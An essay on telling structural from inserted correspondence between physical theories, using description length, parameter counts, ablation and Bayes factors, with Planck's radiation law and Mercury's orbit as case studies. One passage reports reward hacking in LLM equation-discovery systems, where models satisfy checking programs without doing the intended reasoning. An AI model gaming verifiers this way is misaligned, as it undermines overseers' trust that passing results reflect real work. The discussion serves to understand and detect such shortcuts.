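# Using description length, parameter counts and ablation to detect terms added to a theory only to pass its limits

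## How a theory can be made to pass a limit, and three tests for it

In physics, a limit is a condition, such as low speed, weak gravity or high temperature, under which a new theory has to give the same results as an older one that experiment has already confirmed. Special relativity has to agree with Newton's mechanics for slow bodies, and quantum mechanics has to agree with classical mechanics wherever classical mechanics works. The agreement is a structural correspondence if it follows from assumptions that the new theory needs for other purposes. If the theory's author instead added a term that produces the old result and does nothing else, it is an inserted correspondence. Both kinds of theory pass the limit, so checking it does not distinguish them.

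Three measures might reveal a term added to a theory only to pass a limit: the length of the theory written out in full, the number of constants its author had to adjust, and the effect of removing the suspect term. Statisticians developed the first two to choose between models of data. Experimenters use the third, ablation, to find out which part of a system produces a given effect. Each has to be adapted for this purpose.

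### Why a new theory has to recover the old one

The philosopher of science Heinz Post gave the requirement its general form in 1971. *The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) quotes him as saying that an acceptable new theory accounts for its predecessor's success by "degenerating" into that older theory under the conditions where tests have confirmed it well. Philosophers call this the generalised correspondence principle. It is needed because an experiment that agreed with Newton two centuries ago still does, and a theory that contradicts the experiment is wrong, whatever its other merits.

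Crowther (2017), in *Inter-theory Relations in Quantum Gravity*, holds that a new theory must meet two conditions to be accepted. It must preserve the old theory's success, and it must explain why the old theory succeeded although it was strictly incorrect. She also describes correspondence as a "shortcut to results", because a physicist who shows that the new equations approach the old ones need not derive every old result again. Crowther admits that the shortcut may fall short of proof. No fixed amount of agreement establishes that two theories match across a whole domain, so in practice experts decide when they have seen enough. An inserted term can pass because checking the limit of one equation tests preservation in only one place and does not test explanation.

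Insertion is not always a fault. Physicists looking for a quantum theory of gravity routinely build pieces of established theory into their proposals by hand, and Crowther accepts that the resulting agreement gives a proposal some support. But it does not guarantee that the established theory can be recovered from the proposal. Her examples are loop quantum gravity and causal set theory. Physicists first constructed the basic structures of both from ordinary spacetimes, yet both still have difficulty recovering spacetime, because they also allow many other structures and neither yet has a dynamics that selects the right ones.

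### Programs that earn a reward for the right limit

The question has become more practical with symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of data, choosing the operations as well as the constants. Physicists often know how a law must behave at its extremes before they know the law. *Neural-Guided Symbolic Regression with Asymptotic Constraints* (2019) used that knowledge to guide the search by giving a neural network the leading power that the unknown expression should have in its limits.

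In *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) include a limit in the reward. Their system trains a language model during the search to propose better equations. The reward rises with the fit to the data and falls with the number of symbols in the expression. Once a candidate fits to within a set error, the reward also falls for each physical constraint it violates. In their work on turbulence, one of these constraints is the limit very close to a wall, where the stress in the fluid must vary as the cube of the distance from the wall. The penalty depends on whether the finished expression obeys this cubic law, not on how it came to obey it. A clumsy way of obeying the law lowers the reward only by using more symbols.

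AI researchers call the general danger reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines as taking shortcuts that meet the formal requirements of a task while violating its intended objective. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a version close to the one discussed here, in which models trained on reasoning tasks produce answers that satisfy the checking program without doing the reasoning the task was meant to exercise. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests a possible cause. If training rewards only a matching final answer, the objective does not distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by searching. The paper presents this as a conjecture and leaves the controlled training experiment to others.

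None of these three works is about the limits of physical theories, so applying them to an equation generator is an inference. The inference seems fairly safe, because an inserted limit is much easier to find than a derived one, since a single recipe produces it for almost any theory.

### A kinetic energy with a switch in it

The following example is the author's own and comes from no published work. In special relativity a body of mass m moving at speed v has the kinetic energy

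T = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = (1 − v²/c²)^(−½)

and c is the speed of light. Expanding γ in powers of v²/c² gives

T = ½mv²(1 + ¾v²/c² + …).

For a slow body the bracket is practically 1, which leaves Newton's ½mv². The correspondence is structural because ½mv² comes from the exponent −½ in γ and wasn't added separately. Relativity needs the same γ to calculate how much a moving clock slows and how momentum grows with speed.

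Now take a rival formula:

T = s(v)·½mv² + (1 − s(v))·G(v), where s(v) = 1/(1 + (v/v₀)⁴).

The factor s is a switching function. It is close to 1 when v is far below the chosen speed v₀ and close to 0 when v is far above it, so the formula passes from Newton's law to some other law G as the body speeds up. To see what happens at low speed, divide the rival energy by ½mv². Since 1 − s equals s·(v/v₀)⁴, the ratio is

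s·[1 + 2G(v)v²/(mv₀⁴)].

Suppose that, near v = 0, the size of G never exceeds some number B. The second term in the bracket is then at most 2Bv²/(mv₀⁴) in size, which shrinks to zero with v. Since s also tends to 1, the ratio tends to 1, and the rival has the Newtonian limit however G behaves at higher speeds. For example, setting G = mc² would give every fast body the same kinetic energy regardless of its speed, yet this absurd theory passes the check.

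The exponent was set to 4 so that the theory would pass the limit. With an exponent of 2, the ratio would tend to 1 + 2G(0)/(mv₀²), and the limit would fail unless G were zero for a body at rest.

A stricter examiner might also ask for the first relativistic correction, the term ¾v²/c². The rival can match this too if its author holds G at 3mv₀⁴/(8c²) for small v. In relativity the ¾ follows from the same γ, whereas the rival's author has to set one more constant to get it. A stricter check makes the author specify more to insert a term, but it does not prevent insertion.

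Crowther distinguishes numerical correspondence, where two theories agree on the values of some quantities, from law correspondence, where an equation of the old theory appears in the new one. The rival has both, since ½mv² is written into its formula, but it does not explain why Newton's expression worked.

### The length of the theory

The first measure treats a theory as a means of sending data in compressed form. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a table of heights from which someone has dropped an object, with the time of each fall. One could transmit every entry. It is cheaper to transmit the coefficients of Newton's law of fall, then the heights, and then only the small deviations of the measured times from the calculated ones. The basic two-part code turns this into a rule for choosing among hypotheses: prefer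 the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the length of the description of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the description of the data D with the hypothesis's help. This is the minimum description length principle, or MDL, in its simplest form.

The standard definition of the second part is L(D|H) = −log P(D|H), where P(D|H) is the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the data. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a measurement z standard errors from the predicted value adds z²/2 nats more than one that matches it exactly. Because both parts are measured in the same unit, a decrease in one can offset an increase in the other. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) states that parameters that take more bits to describe must reduce the data term by correspondingly more.

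Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, calculates the description length of a formula by counting the logarithm of the number of distinct symbols in use for each symbol, then adding the length needed to state the constants to a sensible precision. The switch s consists of eight symbols: a reciprocal, a plus sign, the number 1, a power, a division, v, v₀ and the number 4. At ln 8 nats each, they come to 16.6 nats. Stating v₀ to about 3 per cent adds roughly 3.5, so the switch adds about 20 nats, not counting the symbols needed to join it to the rest of the formula.

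That figure depends on the language. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another, so the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary" without some further principle for choosing the code. In Desmond's example, tan(x) has a shorter description than sin(x)/cos(x) if the permitted operations include the tangent. Similarly, an author who adopts a notation with a symbol for a switch can write s in two or three symbols and avoid most of the 20 nats. Anyone comparing two theories by length therefore has to fix the notation before looking at either.

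### The number of constants

An older and cruder measure counts only the free parameters, the constants whose values the theory leaves open. Two formulas are in common use, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 ln L̂ + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L̂ + k ln N

Here L̂ is the highest probability the theory can give the data by adjusting its k free parameters, and N is the number of data points. Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. If the errors follow a bell curve of known width, −2 ln L̂ is the sum of squared misfits, χ², plus a constant. An additional parameter then improves AIC only if it reduces χ² by more than 2, and improves BIC only if it reduces χ² by more than ln N.

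Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, derive the BIC penalty by averaging the probability of the data over all values that the parameters might have had, instead of picking the best values. A theory with many parameters has many bad settings, and these pull the average down. For a sharply peaked likelihood, the result is approximately the BIC formula, with the size of the measurement noise counted as one more parameter. They also show that the description length of a theory with its data is half the BIC plus the length needed to state the theory's formula, which BIC leaves out.

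This is a serious gap for detecting an inserted term. Suppose the rival's author sets v₀ = c and G = mc². The formula then contains a switch, an exponent chosen to pass the limit and a nonsensical high-speed law, but it has no constant that relativity lacks. AIC and BIC therefore give both theories the same penalty. People who calculate these criteria normally count only what they fitted to data, so they would leave out the exponent 4, although one could argue that it is a parameter because the author fitted it to the limit.

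The two criteria can also give opposite results for the same theory, because they penalize each extra parameter by different amounts. In *CosmoAgent*, Alexander, Gouskos and colleagues (2026) had eight language models choose candidate theories of dark energy and modified gravity from a fixed grammar of 141 possible terms, and compared each with the standard cosmological model on distances from supernovae and from the clustering of galaxies. The best candidate has five free parameters against the standard model's three, and its χ² is lower by 7.33. AIC adds 4 for the two extra parameters, which leaves the candidate ahead by 3.33. With 1,833 data points, BIC instead adds 2 ln 1833, about 15.03, which puts the candidate behind by 7.70.

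Alexander and colleagues point out that neither criterion accounts for picking one theory out of a very large number. Their models made 8,000 proposals, and 1,099 of them beat the standard model on AIC. Among thousands of formulas, some will score well by luck, and counting the constants in the winner doesn't correct for how many others were tried. The researchers also left Solar System tests for later work, so these scores don't show whether a candidate reproduces ordinary gravity near the Sun.

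### Taking the term out

In machine learning, an ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove one component and measure what gets worse. When Wang and colleagues removed the physical constraints from their method's reward, the resulting equations had larger errors, and the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data grew. They concluded that the constraints were useful. A theory can be tested the same way, by removing or replacing a term and checking which limits the theory still passes and which of its other predictions still hold.

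Checking whether the limit fails without the suspect term does not distinguish the two kinds of correspondence, because changing the part of a theory that produces a limit always makes the limit fail. Setting s to 0 everywhere in the rival with v₀ = c/10 and G = mc² gives slow bodies the energy mc² instead of ½mv². Relativity also loses the limit if we replace the exponent −½ in γ with another number k. The expansion becomes 1 − kv²/c² + …, and the kinetic energy of a slow body becomes −k·mv², which equals Newton's value only if k is −½. With k = −1, for instance, every slow body has twice the energy it should have.

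A second question is needed: does anything else fail? At nine-tenths of the speed of light the two cases come apart.

| Change | Energy of a slow body | Energy at 0.9c, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rival: s set to 0 | mc² instead of ½mv² | 0.9999mc² and 1.0000mc² |
| Relativity: exponent −½ replaced by −1 | mv² instead of ½mv² | 1.29mc² and 4.26mc² |

Without the switch, the theory fails the limit, but its predictions for fast bodies change by no more than one part in ten thousand. Changing the exponent in relativity alters the energy at every speed above zero. It also spoils other predictions, such as how slowly a moving clock runs. At 0.9c, the clock would run slow by a factor of 5.26 instead of the 2.29 that relativity gives with the correct exponent. If removing a term makes a theory fail its limit and changes nothing else, someone probably added the term to pass the limit.

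Even this simple case has two complications. The first is that at speeds near v₀ the switch is close to neither 1 nor 0, so removing it does change the rival's predictions there. If experiments had confirmed the rival in that band of speeds, s would also be needed to match those results, and the case against it would be much weaker. The second question therefore has to be about predictions that someone has tested, or at least could test. The other complication is that "remove" is ambiguous. Setting s to 1 instead of 0 also gets rid of the switch, but it leaves Newton's formula in force at all speeds. This keeps the limit and loses the high-speed predictions, so it is an ablation of G. The tester has to name the suspect term, here the Newtonian piece together with the factor that turns it on, before deciding what removing it means.

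An easier substitute, penalising terms with small coefficients, would usually miss a term inserted to pass a limit. Wang and colleagues penalise any term whose fitted coefficient is small compared with the others, because such a term is probably redundant. That is reasonable for terms that come from fitting noise, but a term that supplies all the energy at low speed has a coefficient of ordinary size.

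### When a patch pays for itself

An inserted term often makes the total description shorter. Suppose a physicist who has never heard of relativity has a law, G, that works well for fast bodies but fails for slow ones. Adding the switch raises L(H) by about 20 nats and lowers L(D|H) by however much misfit it removes. If it removes more than 20 nats, the patched theory has the smaller total. The switch can pass this low threshold by bringing the prediction into agreement with a single measurement that was 6.4 standard errors away, or with 41 measurements that were each one standard error away.

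The imbalance becomes extreme when a theory must pass a limit. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo note that the length of a model's description is fixed while the data term grows in proportion to the number of observations. Requiring a theory to reproduce Newton exactly at low speed in effect supplies unlimited data at low speed. Any theory that misses the limit then has an unlimited misfit, so a patch of any finite length is worth adding. AIC and BIC also favor the patch, because a misfit that grows like N eventually outweighs a penalty of 2 or ln N per constant. Favoring the patched theory is not an error, since it describes the observations more briefly than the unpatched one and description length measures only brevity.

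Away from the limit, where data are scarce, the measure can make the opposite error and penalise a law with an excellent derivation. Desmond scored the Friedmann equation, which follows from general relativity and gives the expansion rate of the universe, against every simple formula his program could generate. A shorter formula beat it by 7.12 nats on 32 measurements from ageing galaxies, and a different one beat it by 4.91 nats on 1,590 supernovae. He considers it premature to rule the Friedmann equation out. Over the range of the data, the winning formulas behave almost exactly as it does, so they fit about equally well and the shorter expression scores better.

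Description length therefore counts against a patch only when someone can produce a shorter theory that fits as well. In the kinetic-energy example, relativity is that theory, and it makes the 20 nats for the switch clearly unnecessary. Without relativity as a candidate, the patched formula may have the best available score, because Grünwald's rule selects from a list of candidate models, and that list can't include a derivation nobody has found yet.

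## Planck's radiation law: a formula fitted between two limits and derived afterwards

Max Planck presented the same formula to the German Physical Society twice in 1900. On 19 October he offered it as an expression that fitted the latest measurements of heat radiation. On 14 December he derived it from an assumption about how energy divides among the oscillators in matter. Because the formula was the same, if a test gives different results for the two presentations, the difference must come from the derivation.

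### Wien's law and the long waves

The formula gives the spectrum of black-body radiation, which is the radiation that a hot body gives off if it absorbs all the light falling on it. Gustav Kirchhoff argued in 1859 that this spectrum does not depend on the body's shape or material. In 1893 Wilhelm Wien showed from thermodynamics that the energy density u at frequency ν and temperature T must have the form ν³f(ν/T), which left a single function f to find. He later proposed an exponential. Passon and Grebe-Ellis (2017), in *Planck's radiation law, the light quantum, and the prehistory of indistinguishability*, write his law as

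u = (8πν³/c³)·b·exp(−aν/T),

where c is the speed of light and a and b are constants fitted to the data.

To derive this law, Planck modelled the black body as a set of charged oscillators, which he called resonators, and showed that u = (8πν²/c³)U, where U is the average energy of a resonator. To find U he needed the resonator's entropy S as a function of U, because the thermodynamic relation dS/dU = 1/T then connects U to the temperature T. In 1899 he chose an entropy function that led to Wien's law. According to Olivier Darrigol's essay in *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000), Planck believed at the time that his proof of irreversibility allowed no other choice. Within months, infrared measurements contradicted Wien's law, and Planck recognised that his proof allowed infinitely many entropy functions.

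Rubens and Kurlbaum (1901), in *On the Heat Radiation of Long Wave Length Emitted by Black Bodies*, report the decisive measurements. They reflected the radiation several times from crystals that reflect strongly only in a narrow band, which removed almost all other wavelengths. Fluorspar isolated wavelengths of 24.0 and 31.6 micrometres, and rock salt isolated 51.2 micrometres. They varied the temperature of the black body from that of liquid air to about 1500 °C. The table gives some of their rock-salt results as galvanometer deflections in millimetres, relative to a body at 20 °C. They scaled each formula to match the measurement at 1000 °C.

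| Temperature | Measured | Wien | Lummer and Jahnke | Planck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −188 °C | −20.6 | −107.5 | −24.5 | −21.9 |
| 250 °C | 31.0 | 63.5 | 31 | 30.4 |
| 500 °C | 64.5 | 96 | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| 1000 °C | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 1500 °C | 196.8 | 147.5 | 198 | 200 |

Wien's exponential approaches 1 as the temperature rises, so his law sets a ceiling on the radiation at any one wavelength. Here the ceiling corresponds to a deflection of 194 mm, which the measurements had already reached at 1474 °C. Above 0 °C the measured deflection instead rose almost linearly with temperature. The formula of Otto Lummer and Eugen Jahnke also fits well, but experimenters had adjusted two of its exponents to earlier data.

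### Joining the two ends

Planck learned of the straight line on Sunday 7 October, when Heinrich Rubens and his wife visited. *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) bases this account on the recollections of Georg Hettner, a student of Rubens. According to *Planck's Legacy to Statistical Mechanics*, Planck had the new law by late afternoon and sent it to Rubens on a postcard that evening, but *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (2026) says he withdrew for a few days.

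His published account is frank about the method. Planck (1900), in *On an Improvement of Wien's Equation for the Spectrum*, recalls his earlier opinion that Wien's law must be true, and then explains that he had started to construct "completely arbitrary expressions for the entropy" that still satisfied thermodynamics and electromagnetic theory. He worked with the second derivative of the entropy, which takes a simple form at each end of the spectrum. In Wien's law U = bν·exp(−aν/T). Solving for 1/T and differentiating once more gives

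d²S/dU² = −1/(aνU),

which is a constant divided by U for any given frequency. If U is proportional to T, as the long waves indicated, then 1/T is a constant divided by U, and the second derivative is a negative constant divided by U². Planck joined the two with

d²S/dU² = α/(U(β + U)),

where α is negative. When U is much smaller than β, the bracket is practically β and Wien's form returns. When U is much larger, the bracket is practically U and the expression becomes α/U².

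Integrating once gives 1/T = −(α/β)·ln(1 + β/U). The constant of integration is zero because the temperature has to grow without limit as the energy does. Wien's result of 1893 requires β to be proportional to frequency, so β can be written bν, and setting −α = b/a gives

U = bν/(exp(aν/T) − 1).

This differs from Wien's law only in the "−1", which comes from the U that Planck added to β. If the bracket contains β alone, the logarithm becomes ln(β/U) and the "−1" disappears. At high frequency the exponential is so large that subtracting 1 makes almost no difference. At low frequency the exponential is approximately 1 + aν/T, so the 1s cancel and U is approximately (b/a)T.

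Planck's expression changes from one limit to the other without a switching function. Its reciprocal is the sum βU/α + U²/α, in which the first term dominates at low energy and the second at high energy. Besides the fit, Planck chose the expression because it was by far the simplest he knew that made the entropy a logarithmic function of U, a form that probability considerations suggested to him.

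Textbooks often describe this step as an interpolation between Wien's law and the Rayleigh–Jeans law, the classical result that U equals kT at every frequency, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Passon and Grebe-Ellis object that the full Rayleigh–Jeans law appeared only in 1905, and that Planck had not seen the importance of Lord Rayleigh's short note anticipating it. Planck joined Wien's law, which was already established, to new measurements. The linear end, where U is proportional to T, became a limit in the full sense only when physicists recognised that it follows from classical statistical mechanics.

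### The October formula under the three tests

Planck's formula has two constants, a and b, and Wien's also has two. AIC and BIC therefore add no penalty for Planck's improvement at long wavelengths. Lummer and Jahnke's formula fits about as well as Planck's, but AIC and BIC would penalize its two fitted exponents and so would favor Planck's. Rubens and Kurlbaum also preferred Planck's expression, "on account of its simplicity", though they had no formula for measuring simplicity.

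One could argue that the count is too generous because it leaves out the 1 in the denominator. If an adjustable number q replaces the 1, then q = 0 gives Wien's law. For any q between 0 and 1, U still levels off at high temperature, at bν/(1 − q), and for q above 1 it becomes infinite at a finite temperature. Only q = 1 gives the straight line. In this respect the 1 resembles the exponent 4 in the invented kinetic-energy formula, which the usual count also leaves out.

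The "−1" adds little to the description length of Planck's law. Without the factor 8πν²/c³, which both laws share, Wien's law can be written as bν/exp(aν/T), which has ten symbols. Planck's law has twelve because it adds a minus sign and a 1. The two formulas together use nine different symbols, so Desmond's rule assigns ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, to each occurrence of a symbol. The rule also adds the logarithm of any whole number in the formula, which is zero for 1. The "−1" therefore adds 4.4 nats. If we count the different symbols in each formula separately, the difference is 12 ln 9 − 10 ln 7, or 6.9 nats. Both figures are far below the 20 nats for the switch in the kinetic-energy example.

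A single measurement is enough to offset this added description length. At 1500 °C, Wien's law misses the rock-salt reading by 49.3 mm and Planck's by 3.2 mm. Assuming an error of 3 mm for illustration, the misfit adds 135 nats under Wien's law and 0.6 under Planck's. Description length and parameter counts would both have favored the right formula in October, and neither gives any reason to suspect the "−1".

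Ablation does detect the "−1". Without it, the formula becomes Wien's law and no longer gives the straight-line increase of radiation with temperature at long wavelengths. The second question is whether anything else fails, and very little does. With a and b unchanged, the radiation at 51.2 micrometres from a body at 1500 °C falls to about 15 per cent of its previous value. At the peak of the spectrum it falls by only 0.7 per cent, and at shorter wavelengths by less. Two well-confirmed laws still hold: the total radiation grows as the fourth power of the temperature, and the peak wavelength is inversely proportional to the temperature. Rubens and Kurlbaum point out that all the formulas they compared imply both laws.

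An examiner applying the test in October 1900 would have concluded, correctly, that Planck added the "−1" to pass the long-wavelength limit. But the examiner would probably also have mistaken it for a patch to be discarded when someone found a proper theory, whereas the proper theory contains the same term.

### Energy in equal portions

In December Planck kept his relation between u and U and looked for a new route to the entropy. He adopted Ludwig Boltzmann's relation S = k ln W, where W is the number of ways in which N resonators can share a total energy E. If energy is infinitely divisible, there are infinitely many ways. Planck therefore divided E into P equal elements of size ε, and gave the number of ways as

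W = (N + P − 1)!/(P!(N − 1)!).

Passon and Grebe-Ellis explain the formula with a later argument by Paul Ehrenfest and Heike Kamerlingh Onnes. The P elements stand in a row, and N − 1 dividing lines mark where one resonator's share ends and the next begins. There are (N + P − 1)! ways to order these symbols, but exchanging two elements or two lines doesn't change the distribution, so the number of distinct distributions is (N + P − 1)! divided by P!(N − 1)!.

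For large numbers W is approximately (N + P)^(N+P)/(N^N·P^P). Since P = NU/ε, the entropy of one resonator is

S = k[(1 + U/ε)·ln(1 + U/ε) − (U/ε)·ln(U/ε)].

Differentiating once gives dS/dU = (k/ε)·ln(1 + ε/U). Setting this equal to 1/T and solving for U gives

U = ε/(exp(ε/kT) − 1).

Differentiating again gives −k/(U(ε + U)), which is Planck's October expression with α = −k and β = ε. Wien's 1893 result then requires ε to be proportional to the frequency, so Planck set ε = hν.

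Modern textbooks usually reach the formula by another route, which *A Concise History of the Black-body Radiation Problem* (2022) distinguishes from Planck's own. Suppose that a resonator can have only the energies 0, ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, and that the probability of nε is proportional to xⁿ, where x = exp(−ε/kT). The average energy is

U = ε(x + 2x² + 3x³ + …)/(1 + x + x² + …).

The denominator is a geometric series with the sum 1/(1 − x), and the series in the numerator adds up to x/(1 − x)². Dividing gives εx/(1 − x), which is Planck's formula again. This expands to ε(x + x² + x³ + …). Wien's law is the first term, εx, so deleting the "−1" discards every later term. Those terms are negligible at high frequency, where x is tiny, but supply nearly all the energy at low frequency, where x is close to 1.

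### What the derivation changed

After Planck's December derivation, an examiner can still delete the "−1" on paper, but the remaining formula contradicts the assumptions behind it. Removing the term consistently requires changing an assumption, and the effects are no longer confined to one end of the spectrum. One option is to let the energy element ε shrink to zero, as Boltzmann had done for gases. The formula then becomes U = kT at every frequency, which preserves the long-wavelength limit but not Wien's law. The other option is to change the counting. Ehrenfest and Kamerlingh Onnes compared Planck's energy elements with quanta that exist independently of one another. Three independent quanta can occupy two cells in eight ways, but Planck's counting formula gives only four because it ignores which element is which. Counting independent quanta gives Wien's law at all frequencies.

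The December assumptions also connected the "−1" with a quantity outside radiation, the number of molecules in a mole. Because k now appeared in the theory of gases as well, Planck could calculate this number from the radiation measurements, and he obtained 6.175 × 10²³. Repeating his calculation without the "−1" gives about 5.6 × 10²³, because the position of the peak and the total energy then correspond to slightly different constants. The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³. Estimates in 1900 were too scattered to settle a difference of 10 per cent, but the difference was testable. The October formula had no such consequence, because the ratio b/a was not yet connected to molecules.

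The ablation test therefore gives different results in October and December for the same twelve symbols, because it judges a term by the assumptions available for deriving it. "Nothing else fails" means that nothing else fails as far as anyone can yet calculate, so an examiner who finds that a term was inserted should state which assumptions they used. The count of constants also depends on these assumptions, though less obviously. Treated separately, radiation needs a and b, and the theory of gases needs the number of molecules in a mole. Planck's theory covers both with h and k, once the ordinary gas constant is known. Of the three scores, only the length of the formula stayed the same.

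Desmond cites the black-body formula as the most notable scientific law found by trial and error, and notes that its theoretical basis came later. Generalising from a famous success is risky, because fitted formulas that were never derived are mostly forgotten. Max Thiesen's formula and Lummer and Jahnke's, for example, were under consideration in the same year as Planck's.

### How far the answer guided the derivation

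A less flattering reading of Planck's December derivation is that he worked backwards from the entropy he needed, which he could get by integrating his October expression twice. *The Concept 'Indistinguishable'* (2020) reconstructs the remaining steps. Multiplying that entropy by N and writing P for NU/β gives a constant times the logarithm of (N + P)^(N+P)/(N^N·P^P). Anyone familiar with combinatorics could recognise this as a count of ways to distribute P things over N places. Passon and Grebe-Ellis report that most historians think Planck did work backwards. He also had a strong motive, since according to *The Ultraviolet myth* (2024) he felt he had to derive the law no matter what it took, because its entropy expression had no theoretical foundation.

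If that is what happened, Planck may only have moved the insertion one level down, from the "−1" to the energy element. His procedure gives this view some support. Nauenberg, in *Approaches to studying our history*, traces the discrete energies to an 1877 paper in which Boltzmann used them only as a mathematical device for counting. Boltzmann's elements dropped out of the final result, but Planck had to keep his to obtain the law. Albert Einstein pointed out in 1906 that the derivation was also inconsistent if the elements were taken literally, because the relation between u and U treats a resonator's energy as continuous.

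Darrigol defends Planck against the charge of inconsistency. In a gas, the number of molecules at each energy is observable, so the energy elements must be small enough to give a nearly continuous distribution. For Planck's resonators, only the total energy was observable, and nothing in his theory limited the size of an element. On this reading, he had a reason for departing from Boltzmann that did not depend on already knowing the formula. Darrigol agrees with Thomas Kuhn, who argued in 1978 that Planck did not mean to restrict resonators to discrete energies. Planck had told his audience in December that if E/ε was not a whole number, one could take a whole number near it. Martin Klein held that the derivation required discrete energies, while Allan Needell and Peter Galison thought the question mattered little to Planck. Planck could have started from the known formula under any of these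 readings, and the order of his steps may be impossible to establish because most of his manuscripts were lost in the Second World War.

Whether the term is structural depends less on the order of fitting and derivation than on whether the energy element is needed elsewhere in physics. In December 1900 the evidence for this was weak, because h had no use outside the radiation law. Einstein applied quantised energies to the specific heats of solids in 1907, and Niels Bohr applied them to the atom in 1913. Planck took a similar view in his 1920 Nobel lecture. He said that either the quantum was fictitious or his derivation rested on a real physical idea, and he credited the researchers who had applied the quantum elsewhere, rather than his own derivation, with settling the question.

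## Mercury's orbit: general relativity against Newton's law with a fitted exponent

General relativity and Newton's law with a fitted exponent give almost the same value for the advance of Mercury's perihelion, but only the exponent was fitted to produce it. Planck's fitted and derived formulas were identical, so nobody had to choose between them, whereas these are two different laws. An astronomer and a statistician later calculated how much the fitted exponent should count against the modified Newtonian law.

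### An exponent slightly larger than 2

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, slowly moves around the sun. Seen from the earth, it advances by 5,599 arcseconds a century, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. The slow turning of the earth's axis accounts for 5,025 of these and the pull of the other planets for 531. Newton's theory cannot explain the remaining 43.

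In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance as 1/r^(2+ε) instead of 1/r². Norton (2010), in *History of science and the material theory of induction*, explains how this accounts for the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion. Newton had shown that a planet in a nearly circular orbit under such a force returns to its perihelion after 360/√(1 − ε) degrees. If ε is 0.0000001574, the perihelion advances 0.0000283 degrees per revolution, which adds up to 42.35 arcseconds over Mercury's 415 revolutions in a century. Other astronomers kept the exponent at 2 and proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, or a ring of dust near the sun.

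Hall added ε to fit an observation rather than to pass a limit, but scoring it poses the same problem because ε serves no other purpose in the theory.

### The comparison step by step

In *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, Jefferys and Berger (1992) compared general relativity with a "fudged Newtonian" theory, meaning Newton's theory with an adjustable quantity such as ε or the mass of Vulcan. They took their measurement of the unexplained advance, 41.6 ± 1.4 arcseconds a century, from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who argued against relativity in 1921. They took the 1.4 to be a probable error, which is 0.6745 times the standard deviation, and so used a standard deviation of 2.0.

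General relativity predicts 42.9. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability density of measuring a when the expected value is m and the standard deviation is s is

p(a) = exp(−(a − m)²/2s²)/(s√(2π)).

With a = 41.6, m = 42.9 and s = 2.0, this is 0.16. A perfect prediction would have scored 0.20.

The adjustable theory makes no single prediction, so Jefferys and Berger had to give it a prior, a probability distribution over the possible advances chosen before looking at the measurement. They used a normal distribution centred on zero, because Newton's law was well established and large departures from it were less believable than small ones. They set its standard deviation at 50 arcseconds a century, because an effect that moved Mercury's perihelion by 100 would also have disturbed Venus, Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice by the 1920s.

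The measurement error widens this distribution slightly, to √(50² + 2²) = 50.04. Putting m = 0 and s = 50.04 into the formula gives a density of 0.0056 at 41.6. The ratio of the two densities is the Bayes factor:

B = 0.16/0.0056 ≈ 28.6.

The measurement multiplies the odds of general relativity against the adjustable theory by 28.6, whatever they were before. Jefferys and Berger call this moderately strong evidence.

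The arithmetic is right. The standard deviation is closer to 2.08 than to 2.0, which would lower B to 28.0, and using the modern prediction of 42.98 instead of 42.9 would lower it to 27.9.

Unadjusted Newton's law does far worse than either theory. It predicts zero anomalous precession, which is 20.8 standard deviations from the measurement and adds 216 nats of misfit. An astronomer who had never heard of general relativity would therefore have been right to consider ε worth the extra description length.

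### The Ockham factor

The measurement favors general relativity even though the adjustable theory can fit it better. With its constant set to give exactly 41.6, the adjustable theory's density would be 0.20, which is 1.24 times general relativity's. But most of its prior probability is on other values of the constant, and averaging over the prior divides that density by 35, to 0.0056. Dividing 35 by 1.24 gives the 28.6 again, up to rounding.

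This reduction is called the Ockham factor, after the maxim to prefer the simpler explanation. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* explains it as a comparison between the range of values the prior allows and the much smaller range the data allow. Here the prior is 25 times as wide as the measurement error. The rest of the factor of 35 arises because 41.6 is some way from the centre of the prior.

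Dice show the same effect without bell curves. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice*, someone rolls a die that may have 6, 12 or 60 sides and gets a 5. All three dice can produce a 5, but a die with more sides has its probability spread over more outcomes, so the probabilities of a 5 are 1/6, 1/12 and 1/60. The roll therefore favors the six-sided die over the sixty-sided one by ten to one.

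In nats, the adjustable theory pays 3.6 for its constant and gets back 0.2 for its better fit. The net cost is 3.4 nats.

### How wide should the prior be?

Jefferys and Berger admit that the choice of 50 arcseconds looks arbitrary, so they calculated B for every width and found that it never falls below 27.76. Repeating the calculation for a few widths shows where the minimum lies and how fast B grows on either side of it.

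| Standard deviation of the prior (arcseconds a century) | Bayes factor for general relativity | In nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17,000 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 69 | 4.2 |
| 42 | 27.8 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 28.6 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 44 | 3.8 |
| 500 | 203 | 5.3 |
| 5,000 | 2,024 | 7.6 |

B is large at the two ends of the table for different reasons. With a very narrow prior, the theory wrongly predicts an advance close to zero. A very wide prior spreads probability over values far from the observed advance, and each further tenfold increase in width multiplies B by about ten, without limit.

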